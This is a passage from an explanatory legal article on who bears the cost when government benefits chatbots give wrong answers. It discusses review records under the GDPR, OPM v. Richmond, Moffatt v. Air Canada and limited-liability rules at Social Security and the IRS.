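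In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it complied, so a benefits agency that keeps no record of its reviews would also struggle to show that they were more than symbolic.

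It is less clear what such a record should contain. A low reversal rate could mean that staff approve everything, or that the AI is nearly always right. Even a log of opened documents can't show that anyone read them. Testing whether staff catch planted errors would provide better evidence, but none of these laws requires agencies to do this.

### A wrong answer, but no decision to appeal

Suppose a man on low wages asks a state's chatbot whether he can get food benefits. The chatbot wrongly answers that he earns too much, so he doesn't apply. Three months later, a caseworker tells him that he would have qualified.

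The agency never made a decision about him, so the review rules help him little and he has nothing to appeal. The federal memorandum's right to human review and appeal wouldn't help either, because it covers harmful decisions and doesn't bind states.

His best first step is to apply immediately, attach a copy of the conversation and ask the agency to backdate his claim. The agency has to give him a written decision. If it refuses, he can ask for a hearing, and for food benefits he normally has 90 days to do so. But the hearing officer has to apply the programme's rules, and food benefits normally start from the date of application, so he would probably get future payments but not the payments for the three months.

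A wrong answer that gets someone too much money can also cost them later, because states generally have to reclaim overpaid food benefits even if the agency caused the mistake.

An error in a person's record is easier to correct. If software misread a pay slip, the person can send it again and ask for a new decision. In the EU, the GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. That right doesn't help with a chatbot's general statement about the law, because it isn't personal data.

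The man can also complain to the agency, and then to an ombudsman if there is one. A complaint rarely changes what the benefits rules allow, but it may lead to an apology or compensation. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can recommend compensation but can't order it. A complaint may also alert the agency that its chatbot is giving everyone the same wrong answer.

To use any of these routes, he needs proof of what the chatbot told him. Asking again may not help, because the answer may have changed. Agencies could solve this cheaply by letting people download a dated copy of each conversation.

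### Why governments often don't have to honour mistaken advice

In the leading American case, human staff gave the wrong advice. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, received a federal disability pension that he could lose by earning too much. He asked a Navy personnel office about the earnings limit, and the staff gave him out-of-date information, some of it in writing. Relying on it, he took extra work and lost six months of payments, worth almost $4,000.

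In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against Richmond. The Constitution allows the government to spend money only as Congress has authorised, and Congress hadn't authorised a pension for someone with his earnings. An employee's mistake couldn't change that, because otherwise officials could in effect rewrite a law by misstating it.

Suing for damages is difficult too. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits against the US government, excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. California law protects public bodies from liability for an employee's misrepresentation, even an intentional one. That law doesn't mention chatbots, but a resident suing over a chatbot's wrong answer would still face a serious obstacle, because public bodies in California are generally liable only where a statute makes them so.

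English courts are somewhat more generous and sometimes hold a public body to a clear and unambiguous promise if breaking it would be unfair. They rarely do so if keeping the promise would mean breaking a statute, and acting on a mistaken answer about eligibility usually would.

### What did the Air Canada ruling decide?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund.

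British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

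Some of this reasoning would probably apply to a public agency. A court would be very unlikely to accept that a government's chatbot is responsible for itself, and linking to the right page doesn't excuse an agency any more than it excuses an airline.

A court may not reach the same result in a case against a government agency, however. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada. An airline is free to honour a discount that its chatbot promised, while an agency usually can't pay a benefit that the law doesn't allow. American agencies also have the legal protections that defeated claims like Richmond's. Government chatbots usually carry a warning that their answers may be wrong, so an agency could argue that relying on an answer without checking it was unreasonable. That argument is weaker if the agency advertises the chatbot as the quick way to get an official answer.

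### Should agencies be liable for wrong answers?

The case for stricter liability is that the agency can prevent the mistake and the resident usually can't. The agency chooses the documents, runs the tests and can read the logs. If it pays nothing for wrong answers, it has less reason to do this work well. New York City, for example, was slow to withdraw its faulty business chatbot. Liability also seems fairer, since otherwise the whole loss falls on someone who followed advice on an official website.

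In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court gave the main argument against liability. If the government had to pay for its employees' wrong statements, it would probably give people less information and control it more strictly. An agency can easily do this with a chatbot by setting it to refuse more questions. People who get no answer from the official chatbot may ask a general-purpose one instead, and then have no claim against the agency.

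Both arguments are plausible, and US law already has rules for employees' mistakes that fall between full liability and none. If a Social Security employee's misinformation leads someone not to apply for certain benefits, the agency can treat the person as having applied when they received it. The tax authority, the IRS, must cancel a penalty that resulted from its own incorrect written advice if the taxpayer had asked for the advice in writing and given accurate information.

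These rules restore a lost date or remove a penalty, but they don't give anyone a benefit or tax cut they aren't legally entitled to. This limits the cost and avoids most of the problem in *Richmond*. The Social Security rule dates from 1989, and the agency has gone on answering questions, so an agency can evidently accept limited responsibility for its answers and still give them.

Both rules refer to information from an officer or employee, so it is uncertain whether they cover a chatbot. Legislatures could extend them to any official tool and adopt similar rules for other benefits. The man who didn't apply for food benefits would then receive the three months he missed, if he had qualified for them and could produce the conversation.
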